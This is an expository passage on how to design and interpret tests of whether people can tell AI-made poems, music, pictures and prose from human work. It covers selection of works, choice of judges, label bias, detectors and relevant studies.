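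Béchard also changed the stanza breaks in GPT-4's poems. GPT-4 tended to write in four-line stanzas, which he thought would give it away, so he moved the breaks to match the human poem or to fall where they seemed natural. That removed one of the clues in Davis's rule. The change makes sense for testing whether GPT-4's wording looks human, but not for testing whether its poems do as it writes them.

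### Famous or ordinary human work

In an earlier experiment, Köbis and Mossink compared GPT-2 with people who had no training in poetry. Thirty people recruited online turned two given opening lines into a poem of at least eight lines. The whole task took about 11 minutes on average. The researchers hand-picked GPT-2's poems and required them to have some poetic feature, such as rhyme, rhythm or repetition. Judges identified the poems' origin correctly 50.2% of the time.

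Köbis and Mossink acknowledged that this comparison may have favoured GPT-2, because they had trained it on professional poetry while the people were writing on the spot. Using professional poems in a second experiment made little difference, since judges were still right only 53.7% of the time when the researchers hand-picked GPT-2's poems. But that experiment also used a larger version of GPT-2, which may have offset the stronger human poems.

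The level of the human work matters most for a quality claim. A machine that matches hurried amateurs has only reached their standard. Béchard chose established poets because he worried that poems written for the occasion might set too low a standard.

Judges may recognise famous work. Someone who remembers a poem from school can name its author without noticing anything about how it is written. Porter and Machery avoided the best-known poems, though Davis still recognised two of Eliot's. In Porter and Machery's data, having seen any of the poems before raised the odds of a correct answer by about 6%. *Between the AI and Me* asked listeners whether they knew each piece, and its analysis of the question about AI excluded 345 of 1,920 answers because the listener had already heard the music.

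The spelling or subject of a work can also reveal that it is old, and difficult work can put off readers who lack the background. Organisers who want a high standard without these problems can use recent, little-known work by established professionals.

### Narrow styles and short works

The best-known listening tests of computer music used David Cope's program EMI, also called Emmy. EMI cut a composer's existing pieces into fragments and reassembled them. According to Hofstadter's *Sounds Like Bach*, the two main constraints were that each voice had to flow from note to note much as it did in the originals, and that each fragment had to go in a similar position in the piece.

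Hofstadter often played audiences a few short pieces for two voices, at least one by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked them to vote on which was which. Usually about two thirds picked the real Bach. He also played a mazurka (a Polish dance) by Chopin and one by EMI. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the teachers of composition and music theory got the two the wrong way round.

In another test, the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach, one by EMI, one by the music theorist Steve Larson and one by Bach. *Algorithmic Music* (Garcia, 2015) recounts that the audience took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's. Larson's piece was a two-part invention, a simple form, according to *Music*, a repost of a *New York Times* report.

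These results are striking, especially the one at Eastman, because the listeners were experts. But each of those two votes concerned a single piece by EMI, and Hofstadter does not say how it was chosen. Cope had many pieces to choose from, since he later put 5,000 of EMI's Bach-style chorales on his website. In 1992 he ran a test with about 2,000 visitors at an AI conference, using real Mozart and EMI's imitations, and Cope himself said that it had "absolutely no scientific value".

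The style also helped EMI. A short invention or mazurka follows strict conventions, and EMI built its versions from pieces that followed them. In a piece lasting a minute or two, much of what sounds like Chopin may come from patterns Chopin wrote. Hofstadter distinguished shallow from deep aspects of style and wondered whether listeners were responding only to a composer's familiar gestures. A test that used whole sonatas or symphonies, which EMI also generated, would have given listeners more chance to notice if the music lacked direction.

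Haiku raise the same difficulty in poetry. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), a study of AI-written classical Chinese poetry, describes an experiment in which people could not tell human haiku from AI haiku, and points to the form's 17 syllables and reliance on ambiguous images as an explanation. Classical Chinese poems are hard to tell apart partly because poets and AI models draw on the same images, allusions and rhetorical devices. A tight form leaves less room for a machine's mistakes and for choices by a human poet that a machine would not make.

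A narrow test can support a narrow claim, such as the earlier one about Bach-style chorales. But Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that treating style imitation as problem-solving leaves out much of what people mean by creativity, including exploring and transforming a style. Success in one style may also be weak evidence of success in another. A bossa nova guitar accompaniment depends on subtle timing and substituted chords, while an hour of lounge music depends on building up slowly and knowing how to end. Pachet and Roy (2015), in *(Manufac) Turing Tests for Music*, saw no evidence that the two tasks have anything in common.

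Length is harder to get right, because longer works take more time to judge. The clips in *Between the AI and Me* lasted 15 seconds, so each listener could hear 60 of them in about an hour, but they were too short to show how a whole song develops. Pachet and Roy want many works per test, since otherwise a program that can only write small variations on one tune could pass. They also admit that few people want to listen to hundreds of computer-generated pieces. An organiser can divide the works among more judges, but each judge should still see several by the same machine in order to notice whether they are all alike. This matters because AI poems have tended to vary less than human ones, according to research cited in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry.

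### Selection on both sides: Alexander's pictures

Scott Alexander carefully selected both the human and the AI works for his 2024 online picture test, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*. He had planned to use 40 pictures, five human and five AI in each of four styles: Renaissance, 19th-century, abstract or modern, and digital. But people who make AI art sent him so many good pictures that he increased the total to 50.

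Alexander threw out AI pictures with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar faults, and avoided most pictures in the recognisable "house style" of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He chose prestigious human works but avoided pop art and pictures with text or complicated poses such as wrestling, because AI models of the time did these badly and including them would have suggested a human artist.

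The final set had 24 human and 26 AI pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the full data of 542,208 judgments by 11,123 people. The median score was 60%. People judged the AI pictures to be human 42% of the time and the human pictures 63% of the time.

Alexander wanted to find out whether people could recognise AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, so it was reasonable to remove the obvious clues. He said this made the set unrepresentative of a world in which many AI pictures have visible faults, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often people would have recognised AI pictures they came across online in 2024. Image generators have also improved since, so the faults he screened out are a poor guide to what people would notice today.

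Even within the 50 pictures, the choice of works strongly affects the result. Excluding people who named it as their favourite, 83% judged the AI picture *Paris Scene* to be human-made, but only 9% thought so of another AI picture, *Ancient Gate*. An organiser could therefore have reported a success for AI by using only pictures like the first, or a failure by using only pictures like the second.

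Alexander included human and AI pictures in every style so that style wouldn't reveal which were which, and he warned people not to rely on it. They still tended to judge 19th-century pictures to be human and digital ones to be AI. They judged all the AI Impressionist pictures to be human, and the only human one, a village scene by Gauguin, to be AI. If he had paired old paintings with digital AI art, people could have scored well just by recognising the style.

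### Rules for choosing and reporting works

1. **Write down which works the claim covers, then sample from them.** If the claim is about short poems in English, draw up a list of subjects and forms before generating anything. Use the same list to find the human poems.
2. **Take the machine's works at random, or take the first ones.** Report the model, the prompt and how many works it produced. If somebody picked the best, say who did it, from how many and by what standard. It is better still to include a random group as well, as Köbis and Mossink did.
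3. **Describe the human works just as fully.** Readers need to know whether the makers were amateurs or professionals, how long they had, and whether anyone selected their best work. Ask judges which works they recognise, and analyse those answers separately.
4. **Match whatever the claim is not about.** A test of composition should use the same instruments and recording quality for both sides. Reviewers called EMI's first album stiff when a mechanical piano played it, and a later album with human musicians got better reviews. Report every edit, including changes to layout.
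5. **Use many works and give the score for each.** Ten thousand judges cannot make up for having only three machine poems. An average near 50% may conceal some works that fooled nearly everyone and others that fooled nobody.
6. **Check the machine's works for copying.** Someone who said that a human wrote ChatGPT's first "Chaucer" poem was right, but the answer key marked it wrong.
7. **Look for a simple rule that separates the two sets.** Length, rhyme scheme and stanza form are good places to start. Try the rule on new works too, because it is easy to find one that happens to fit the old ones. If it still works, say that the judges could not tell the works apart, not that the works are indistinguishable.
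8. **Publish the works.** Davis could test Porter and Machery's conclusion only because they had put all hundred poems online.
9. **Limit the claim to what the sample supports.** *Creating a digital poet* (2026) sets a good example. Each participant judged only six poems, three by a human and three by AI, and the paper states that the test does not establish equal literary value or extend to other languages, genres or readers.

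## Choose the judges

The same works can pass with one group of judges and fail with another, depending on the judges' domain expertise and their familiarity with machine output. Domain expertise is trained skill in a field such as poetry, painting or medicine. Familiarity with machine output is experience of what AI systems typically produce. A judge can have either without the other; a poet, for example, may never have used a chatbot.

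Studies sometimes credit judges with expertise that has little to do with the task. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* describes its 46 judges of paintings as having domain expertise because they had studied cognitive science or computer science. Neither subject teaches students to judge paintings, and they can complete either without using an image generator. Noll's technical staff did better than his typists and secretaries, though they were apparently no better at recognising a computer's work.

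### People who know how AI writes

The best evidence on familiarity comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They hired freelancers to read 300 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and AI models wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of a human article. The judges labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision, without being told which answers were right.

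The first five freelancers read 60 articles, 30 of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four did little better than guessing. On average, they identified 57% of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human articles for AI. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, classified almost all of the articles correctly. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background to join the fifth, and took the group's majority verdict on each article. That verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

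| Source of the 30 AI articles | Caught by the majority | Caught by individual judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% to 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% to 100% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 17% to 100% |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid known clues | 100% | 0% to 100% |

The majority never mistook a human article for AI. For the third set, GPT-4o rewrote its articles sentence by sentence. For the last set, the researchers paid the five judges to list the clues they used and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-Pro to write articles that someone following the guidebook would mistake for human writing.

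The successful judges knew specific patterns in AI writing, such as overused words like "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every expert talked the same way. One judge noticed recurring names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The four unsuccessful judges also paid attention to vocabulary, but they suspected any unusual word. They expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, but humans make more. Their average confidence was 4.03, close to the successful judges' 4.39, so organisers cannot find good judges by asking people how sure they are.

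Three of the four unsuccessful judges worked with text, one as a writer and another as a copywriter and author, but had little or no experience of AI. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used chatbots daily, though not for writing. Their results suggest that skill with words is not enough to recognise AI text, though four people are too few to establish this. All five successful judges worked with language and also used AI often, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

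The paper's title describes frequent users of ChatGPT as accurate detectors, which makes the skill sound more common than it was. To find the four extra judges, Russell and colleagues tried ten people who edited AI text, used AI often and had worked as editors or writers. They gave each of them five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five of the ten passed, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the full set of 60. The other six fell short despite having the relevant background. Selecting the best judges made sense because the researchers wanted to find the upper limit of human ability. But the judges were selected using the same 60 articles that make up the first row of the table, so the perfect score in that row partly reflects the selection. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and the judges' majority vote was wrong on only one of them.

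Familiarity with one model does not always carry over to another. One of the five judges had used only ChatGPT and relied heavily on its vocabulary. This judge identified 80% of Claude's articles but mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. Another treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. o1-Pro's articles contained both, and this judge identified five of its 30 articles in the fourth set and none in the fifth. All of these models date from 2024, and someone who learned to recognise them may need to read a good deal of a newer model's work before judging it.

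### Untrained judges and quick training

Many older studies used whoever was available online. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes, cut off soon after 100 words. The workers correctly judged whether a person or a machine wrote the text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

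The judges' explanations show that they focused on the wrong features of the text. They commented on spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as on content, and some took a feature as proof of a human author while others took the same feature as proof of a machine. One worker, reading a story written by GPT-3, thought no machine would understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

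Clark and colleagues then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 other workers. Accuracy on GPT-3 was 52% for workers who read advice on what to look for, 55% for those who practised on three passages with the answers explained, and 53% for those who practised on three pairs of passages. Only practice on single passages made a statistically significant difference overall, and its effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Davis thought that readers of ChatGPT's poems would have scored very high after seeing five examples of each kind. The GPT-3 result is a reason to doubt this, although ChatGPT's habit of writing rhymed four-line stanzas is probably easier to learn to recognise from examples than anything in GPT-3's recipes.

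The gap between these workers and Russell's panel can't be attributed to experience alone. The panel read whole articles, usually of 600 to 800 words, which contain more clues than 100-word passages. GPT-3 also had three human-written samples to continue from, while the later models worked from a title and an instruction. The cleanest comparison is between Russell's two groups, because they read the same 60 articles.

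### What software can find

Automatic detectors can also check whether a difference exists. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four of them on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. The AI passages came from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The best detector, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or AI writing for human, on medium and long passages. It also performed well on passages of under 50 words and on text run through a tool designed to disguise AI writing.

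Jabarian and Imas report on software, not human judges, but Russell's team ran Pangram on its own 300 articles. A version trained on disguised text caught 99.3% of the AI articles, the same share as the panel's majority, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. The four inexperienced judges could not tell AI articles of this kind from human ones.

A score near 50% may mean only that the judges missed the differences. Organisers can look for a simple rule that separates the human and AI works, and can also run a good detector on them before the test. They should report both kinds of detector error, because a detector set to catch more AI text will also mislabel more human text.

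A detector's result doesn't measure quality, because the detector may pick up a difference that no reader cares about. Failing to detect an AI work also doesn't prove that it is like human work. Pangram, for example, failed almost completely on one kind of AI prose, described below.

### Expert ratings without a rubric

Judges of quality need to know what good work looks like. One way to use such judges is Teresa Amabile's 1982 Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate works independently. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, explains that the experts' agreement takes the place of criteria. If people who know the field agree that one collage is more creative than another, their agreement is enough, even if they cannot say exactly why.

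In a typical study, every participant gets the same task, such as writing a story to go with a picture, though later researchers extended the method to works made for different tasks. The organiser often recruits ten or more judges and calculates how well they agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts usually reach 0.8 to 0.9. If agreement is high enough, each work's score is its average rating.

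Judges compare each work only with others in the same group, so scores from one group do not apply to another. A machine's poem that averages 5 out of 6 among students' poems might average 2 among prize-winners' poems. An organiser who wants to compare a machine with professionals has to include professional work in the group.

The judges also have to suit the level of the work. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, suggest that science teachers might judge a primary school science fair better than Nobel laureates in physics would. The teachers know what children's projects are normally like.

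Agreement among judges shows that their ratings are reliable, meaning consistent, but not that they are valid, meaning that they measure what the organiser wants to measure. The argument that they are valid depends on the judges' expertise, and Kaufman and colleagues accept that even experts can misunderstand the instructions or share a bias.

### How far novices agree with experts

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers have often used students instead. To test whether this works, Kaufman and colleagues asked 205 students to spend about ten minutes writing a short science fiction poem modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

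In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) did the same with short stories that students had written in ten minutes. The ten experts were all published writers, and most had advanced degrees in creative writing or English. This time the correlation was 0.71.

| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between experts' and students' average ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |
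| Agreement among ten experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among 106 students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Estimated agreement among ten students | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The students seem to agree at least as well as the experts until the groups are made the same size. The standard correction for this is the Spearman-Brown formula. If *r* is the typical correlation between two individual judges, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

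*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

*r* is about 0.12 for the students rating poems and 0.33 for the poets. Ten such students have a reliability of 0.58, and 106 have 0.94. The average of enough people's ratings becomes stable even if any two of them barely agree, so high reliability in a large crowd is weak evidence of its members' skill.

The students as a group had a fairly stable taste in poems, but it mostly differed from the poets' taste. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.22. If both groups had been measuring the same quality and had differed only through random error, their reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.83 would have produced a correlation of about 0.88 (the square root of their product). Recruiting more students would therefore not have brought their ratings much closer to the poets'.

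Kaufman and colleagues suggest that novices came closer on stories because far more people read fiction than poetry. Partial expertise may also help. In one of Amabile's studies, artists' ratings of children's collages correlated at 0.65 with those of art teachers and at 0.44 with those of psychologists. Training may help as well. In a study by Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran, five people with a background in psychology looked at drawings that experts had already rated, and their own ratings then correlated with artists' ratings at 0.87 and 0.90. That study used only 20 drawings.

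The poems and stories all came from students who had ten minutes to write, so they may have differed little in quality. Kaufman and colleagues expect novices and experts to agree more when the works range from very bad to very good. Most people can probably tell a bad poem from a good one. A test of a capable AI model against a capable poet is more likely to involve the fine distinctions on which novices and experts disagree.

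In Porter and Machery's second experiment, readers rated ChatGPT's poems above those of famous poets. Most of these readers seldom read poetry, the field in which novices and experts agreed so little in the findings above. Their ratings are therefore evidence about what people like them enjoy. Poets, who were not asked, might have ranked the same poems very differently.

### Trained writers and general readers on AI prose

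Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did ask both groups. Their experts were 28 writers, nearly all with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing or studying for one at a leading American programme. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. AI models did the same task in two ways:

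- **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the style and an outline of the content.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. In some trials the judges chose the better-written passage, and in others the one closer to the author's style.

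| AI method and question | MFA-trained readers: odds ratio (AI win rate) | General readers: odds ratio (AI win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted, closeness to the style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned, closeness to the style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

An odds ratio of 8.16 here means that readers chose the AI passage nearly three times as often as the human passage, not eight times. The ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. At a win rate of 74%, the AI passage's odds are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the human passage's are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8. The paper gives the win rates for the fine-tuned model, and the same arithmetic yields approximate rates for the prompted models.

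With prompted AI, the result depended on the choice of judges. The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's writing. An organiser who recruited only one group could have reported a clear failure or a modest success from the same passages, depending on the group. After fine-tuning, the writers moderately preferred the AI's writing, and general readers favoured it on quality much more strongly than before.

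The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the general readers between 0.08 and 0.26.

The trained writers may have rejected the prompted passages because the prose was bad or because it sounded like AI, and the data cannot fully separate the two reasons. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the higher Pangram's AI score, the less often the trained writers chose the passage. General readers showed no such aversion. Measured features of style, mainly the number of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' choices. Clichés are a fault by most literary standards and also a sign of AI, so the writers could have objected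 to them for either reason.

Familiarity with machine output makes someone a better judge of resemblance, but it is a problem in any quality test. A judge who recognises the machine's output is no longer blind and may mark it down for that reason. The reversal after fine-tuning is stronger evidence about quality than the original rejection, because by then the most obvious signs of machine output had gone.

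The study compared AI with talented writers who were paid $75 a passage to imitate someone else, so it does not show that readers prefer AI to Atwood. Passages of 450 words are also too short to test plot or character development. Within those limits, the result seriously challenges the expectation that expert judges will always favour human prose.

#### How the judges explained their choices

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons judges gave, using the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. They counted the majority verdict on each pair. The writers preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of the pairs with prompted AI, but preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of the pairs with fine-tuned AI. The general readers preferred the AI passage in both cases, in 56% of the pairs with prompted AI and 68.9% of the pairs with fine-tuned AI.

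General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One of them, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long, though Wallace was famous for long sentences. The writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, imagery and what the passage revealed about a character, and more often quoted particular lines in support.

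A few weeks later, the lead researcher interviewed 21 of the writers and showed each one pairs that AI had won. In ten, another judge had preferred AI's passage to the writer's own. In five, the writer had chosen AI's passage over a colleague's. Several of the writers were shaken. One felt "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognizing AI writing. Another worried about having rewarded readability over originality, which is close to what the general readers did. A third, who often edited school essays and felt able to spot AI in them, found the fine-tuned passages surprising and frightening.

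These interviews show that professional writers can prefer AI prose without suspecting its origin, but not how often that happens, because the researchers picked only pairs that AI had won. Some writers responded that the value of literature lies instead in the process of writing or the experience behind it. They may be right, but they adopted this standard after seeing the answers, so it cannot settle a test that used a different one.

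### The case for general readers

Most novels are written for readers without degrees in creative writing. If the readers who buy thrillers like a machine's thriller as much as a human's, it seems perverse to let a panel of literary writers overrule them. Kaufman and colleagues make a version of this argument, comparing expert panels to the Academy Awards and novices to the People's Choice Awards. They note that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales may learn more from the novices.

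People can reasonably like different books, so low agreement among general readers does not defeat the argument. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute it to diverse tastes. But it means that an organiser needs many such readers, and that a preference of 57% may reflect a divided audience more than a mild preference shared by most readers.

The argument requires the judges to be the work's audience. Someone who signs up for online surveys and seldom reads poetry is a general reader, but most poets don't write for that person. The right judges for a test of thrillers are people who regularly read them. They also need to read the work as an audience would, because ease of reading counts for a lot in a quick comparison of two short passages and may count for less over 300 pages.

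An audience also cannot judge everything that matters about a work. Patients can say whether a medical explanation was clear and kind, but most cannot tell whether it was correct, so doctors should judge that. General readers are the right judges of what general readers like, but their preference does not prove that AI writes as well as professionals by the standards professionals use.

### Which judges for which claim

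| Claim | Judges to recruit | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people cannot tell the machine's works from human ones | A broad sample of the people the claim is about | How often they use AI, and for what |
| Even skilled judges cannot tell them apart | People who have already recognised the same model's work reliably, with a detector as a second check | Their score on separate practice works |
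| The works are as good by professional standards | Practitioners, teachers or editors who know this kind of work at this level | How well they agree, and whether they guessed which works were the machine's |
| The intended audience likes them as much | Regular readers, listeners or viewers of that kind of work | Whether they would have chosen such a work for themselves |
| The system can do the task reliably | Experts who can set new tasks and recognise a wrong answer | Whether they catch errors that the organiser has planted |

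Evaluators should test skilled judges before relying on them, because six of Russell's ten recruits seemed suitable on paper but did not qualify. The final score should exclude the practice works, and evaluators should repeat the test when a new model comes out.

If the budget allows, a study should recruit two groups of judges and report their results separately. A combined average of the writers and general readers in Chakrabarty's study would mostly have reflected the general readers, who outnumbered the writers 18 to one, and would have hidden the two groups' disagreement over prompted AI.

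Readers of a published test can use the same table in reverse by finding out who the judges were and which row they fit. If a study is reported as showing that AI poetry matches the great poets, and its judges were online volunteers who rarely read poems, it belongs in the first row.

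## Decide what the judges are told and asked

Two organisers can show the same works to the same kind of judges and get different verdicts because only one mentioned AI. People tend to think less of a work when it is labelled as machine-made. Without a label, they form their own beliefs about who made it and tend to credit the works they like to humans.

### Experiments with labels

Moffat and Kelly studied this bias in music in 2006. A small group of listeners rated some pieces and guessed whether a computer had composed them. They rated the computer's music lower, but it may have been worse music. Shank and colleagues avoided this problem in *AI composer bias* (2023) by playing only excerpts by human composers. Listeners still liked the music less when they thought an AI had composed it.

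Judges may still have disliked the music before they believed AI had made it. Researchers can settle this by randomly assigning the label each judge sees. Shank and colleagues manipulated the belief in a second study, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that an AI label makes music less appealing.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran a larger label experiment on literature. They used *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 different styles. They picked 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and an account in Cockney. For each one, they had GPT-4 write a competing version from Queneau's plainest version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite the story as science fiction.

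In a 2025 study, 556 people each read five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The first saw the passages labeled only A and B, and the task never mentioned AI. The second saw true labels, and the third saw the same labels swapped.

| Labels | How often people chose GPT-4's passage | 95% confidence interval |
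|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 52.1% to 58.5% |
| True | 47.8% | 44.6% to 51.0% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 58.4% to 64.6% |

An organiser could therefore have used these passages to report either that readers slightly preferred the AI's work or that they had no preference. Haverals and Martin put the bias at 13.7 percentage points, the difference between the last two rows, which combines the label's effect in both directions. Preference for GPT-4's work was 7.5 points lower with true labels than in the blind group, and 6.2 points higher with swapped labels.

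One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some people may have deferred to a famous author rather than favored human writing in general. Haverals and Martin acknowledge this imbalance, but they tested the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" only on AI judges, whose bias persisted. With the original labels, the AI judges' bias was 34.3 points, well above the human figure, so replacing people with AI judges does not remove the need to hide authorship.

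In *Exercises in Style*, true labels eliminated the AI's lead, but labels don't necessarily have that effect. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published *Bot or not* in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In their first experiment, 1,682 people each read one short story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. According to *Study*, a news report reposted on a writers' forum, there were six stories, three by humans and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Sears and Weisberg told some readers that a human had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

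Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Believing that a human had written a story raised its rating by about 3%. If these effects add up, labeling the stories accurately would roughly halve the AI stories' lead in quality. The label effect is better supported than the AI stories' lead, because readers saw the same stories under both labels, while the lead depends on which three human stories the researchers chose.

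Telling judges who wrote a text can also widen the gap between ratings. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, people rated how much empathy they felt for various stories. When they weren't told who had written each story, human stories averaged 4.01 and stories from a collection by ChatGPT averaged 3.83. When they were told, the averages were 4.10 and 3.61. ChatGPT did better when it based a story on one the participant had supplied. Without labels, these stories averaged 4.30 and the human stories 3.96, but with labels the difference was no longer statistically significant.

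Evidence suggests that judges may not be able to ignore labels identifying AI-written works, even if organisers ask them to. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with a total of 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. People gave lower ratings when they believed that an AI had written the text or helped to write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. The penalty persisted when the researchers tried several ways of reducing it.

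These results leave open whether labels make people harsher on machines or kinder to humans. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, argue for the second explanation in persuasive writing. Choices between labelled pairs cannot settle the question, because a vote for the human passage is also a vote against the AI one. To find out, an organiser should have three separate groups rate each work, one seeing a human label, one an AI label and one no label.

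### What people believe without a label

Hiding the authors' names stops the organiser from influencing what judges believe, but the judges still have beliefs. Chen and colleagues studied these beliefs using data from Alexander's picture test, analysing the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had also judged its origin.

They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time. Other people judged the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. People differ in how readily they answer "human", and pictures differ in how human they look, so Chen and colleagues estimated the difference with a model that allows for both:

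judged human = *b* × favourite + person + picture + error.

Here "judged human" is 1 if a person called a picture human and 0 if not, and "favourite" is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite and 0 if not. The "person" term is someone's general tendency to answer "human", and the "picture" term is how human a picture looks to everybody. After accounting for both, the difference between favourites and other pictures, *b*, was 22.1 percentage points. If the person and picture terms alone give a 50% chance of a "human" answer, the chance is about 72% when the picture is that person's favourite.

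The pattern held for all 50 pictures, and was almost as strong when the favourite was made by AI (21.8 points) as when it was made by a human (22.4). Even *Ancient Gate*, which looked like AI to nearly everyone else, seemed human to 22% of the people who liked it best. People who had seen none of the pictures before showed the same tendency, so the pattern was not just due to people recognising famous paintings they already loved.

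Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it.

Alexander asked for the favourite last, so people might have picked it from the pictures they had already judged human. Porter and Machery asked about quality first in their rating experiment. They showed 696 people ten poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT-3.5, and asked them to rate 14 qualities on seven-point scales. One group read that a named poet had written each poem, and another that an AI program had. A third group of 230 people received no information about the author and, after rating each poem, said whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

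Chen and colleagues reanalysed the third group's answers. For each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality, the chance that the reader judged it human was 11.5 percentage points higher, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. The increase was nearly the same for AI and human poems. Yet readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average (5.30) than the human poems (4.18), so in this set a high rating was evidence of AI authorship, even though readers treated it as evidence of a human author.

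### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues consider four reasons why liking a work and believing in a human maker might go together.

Suspecting that a person painted a picture may make someone enjoy it more, just as a label would. This is plausible because, in Porter and Machery's labelled groups, readers who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than readers who saw an AI label. In the unlabelled group, the gap between poems that a reader believed were human and poems that the reader believed were AI was 0.89 points. The link between belief and enjoyment in Alexander's data was also stronger among people with the lowest opinion of AI art (24.8 points) than among those with the highest (16.6), as one would expect if belief affects enjoyment.

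The enjoyment may come first instead. A reader moved by a poem may reason that only someone with feelings could have written it. Porter and Machery proposed this, and Chen and colleagues call it the "beauty-is-human" inference. It would explain why the link remained fairly strong among people who rated AI art highly. Some people also gave this reason in their comments. When they praised a poem's beauty, emotion or meaning, they judged it human 90% of the time. But only 8.5% of the comments on poems and 1.7% of those on pictures included such praise.

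A third possibility is that something else about the work produces both answers. A poem that makes sense to a reader may be easier to like and also seem less like the output of a machine. This fits Porter and Machery's earlier finding that readers took difficult human poems for machine nonsense. A sense that the artist intended every detail could also affect both answers.

People who both rate a work and guess its origin may want their two answers to match. A reader who has called a poem wonderful may feel awkward attributing it to a chatbot. In an image experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, the order of the two questions made no difference. That doesn't rule out a wish for consistency, because it could affect whichever answer comes second.

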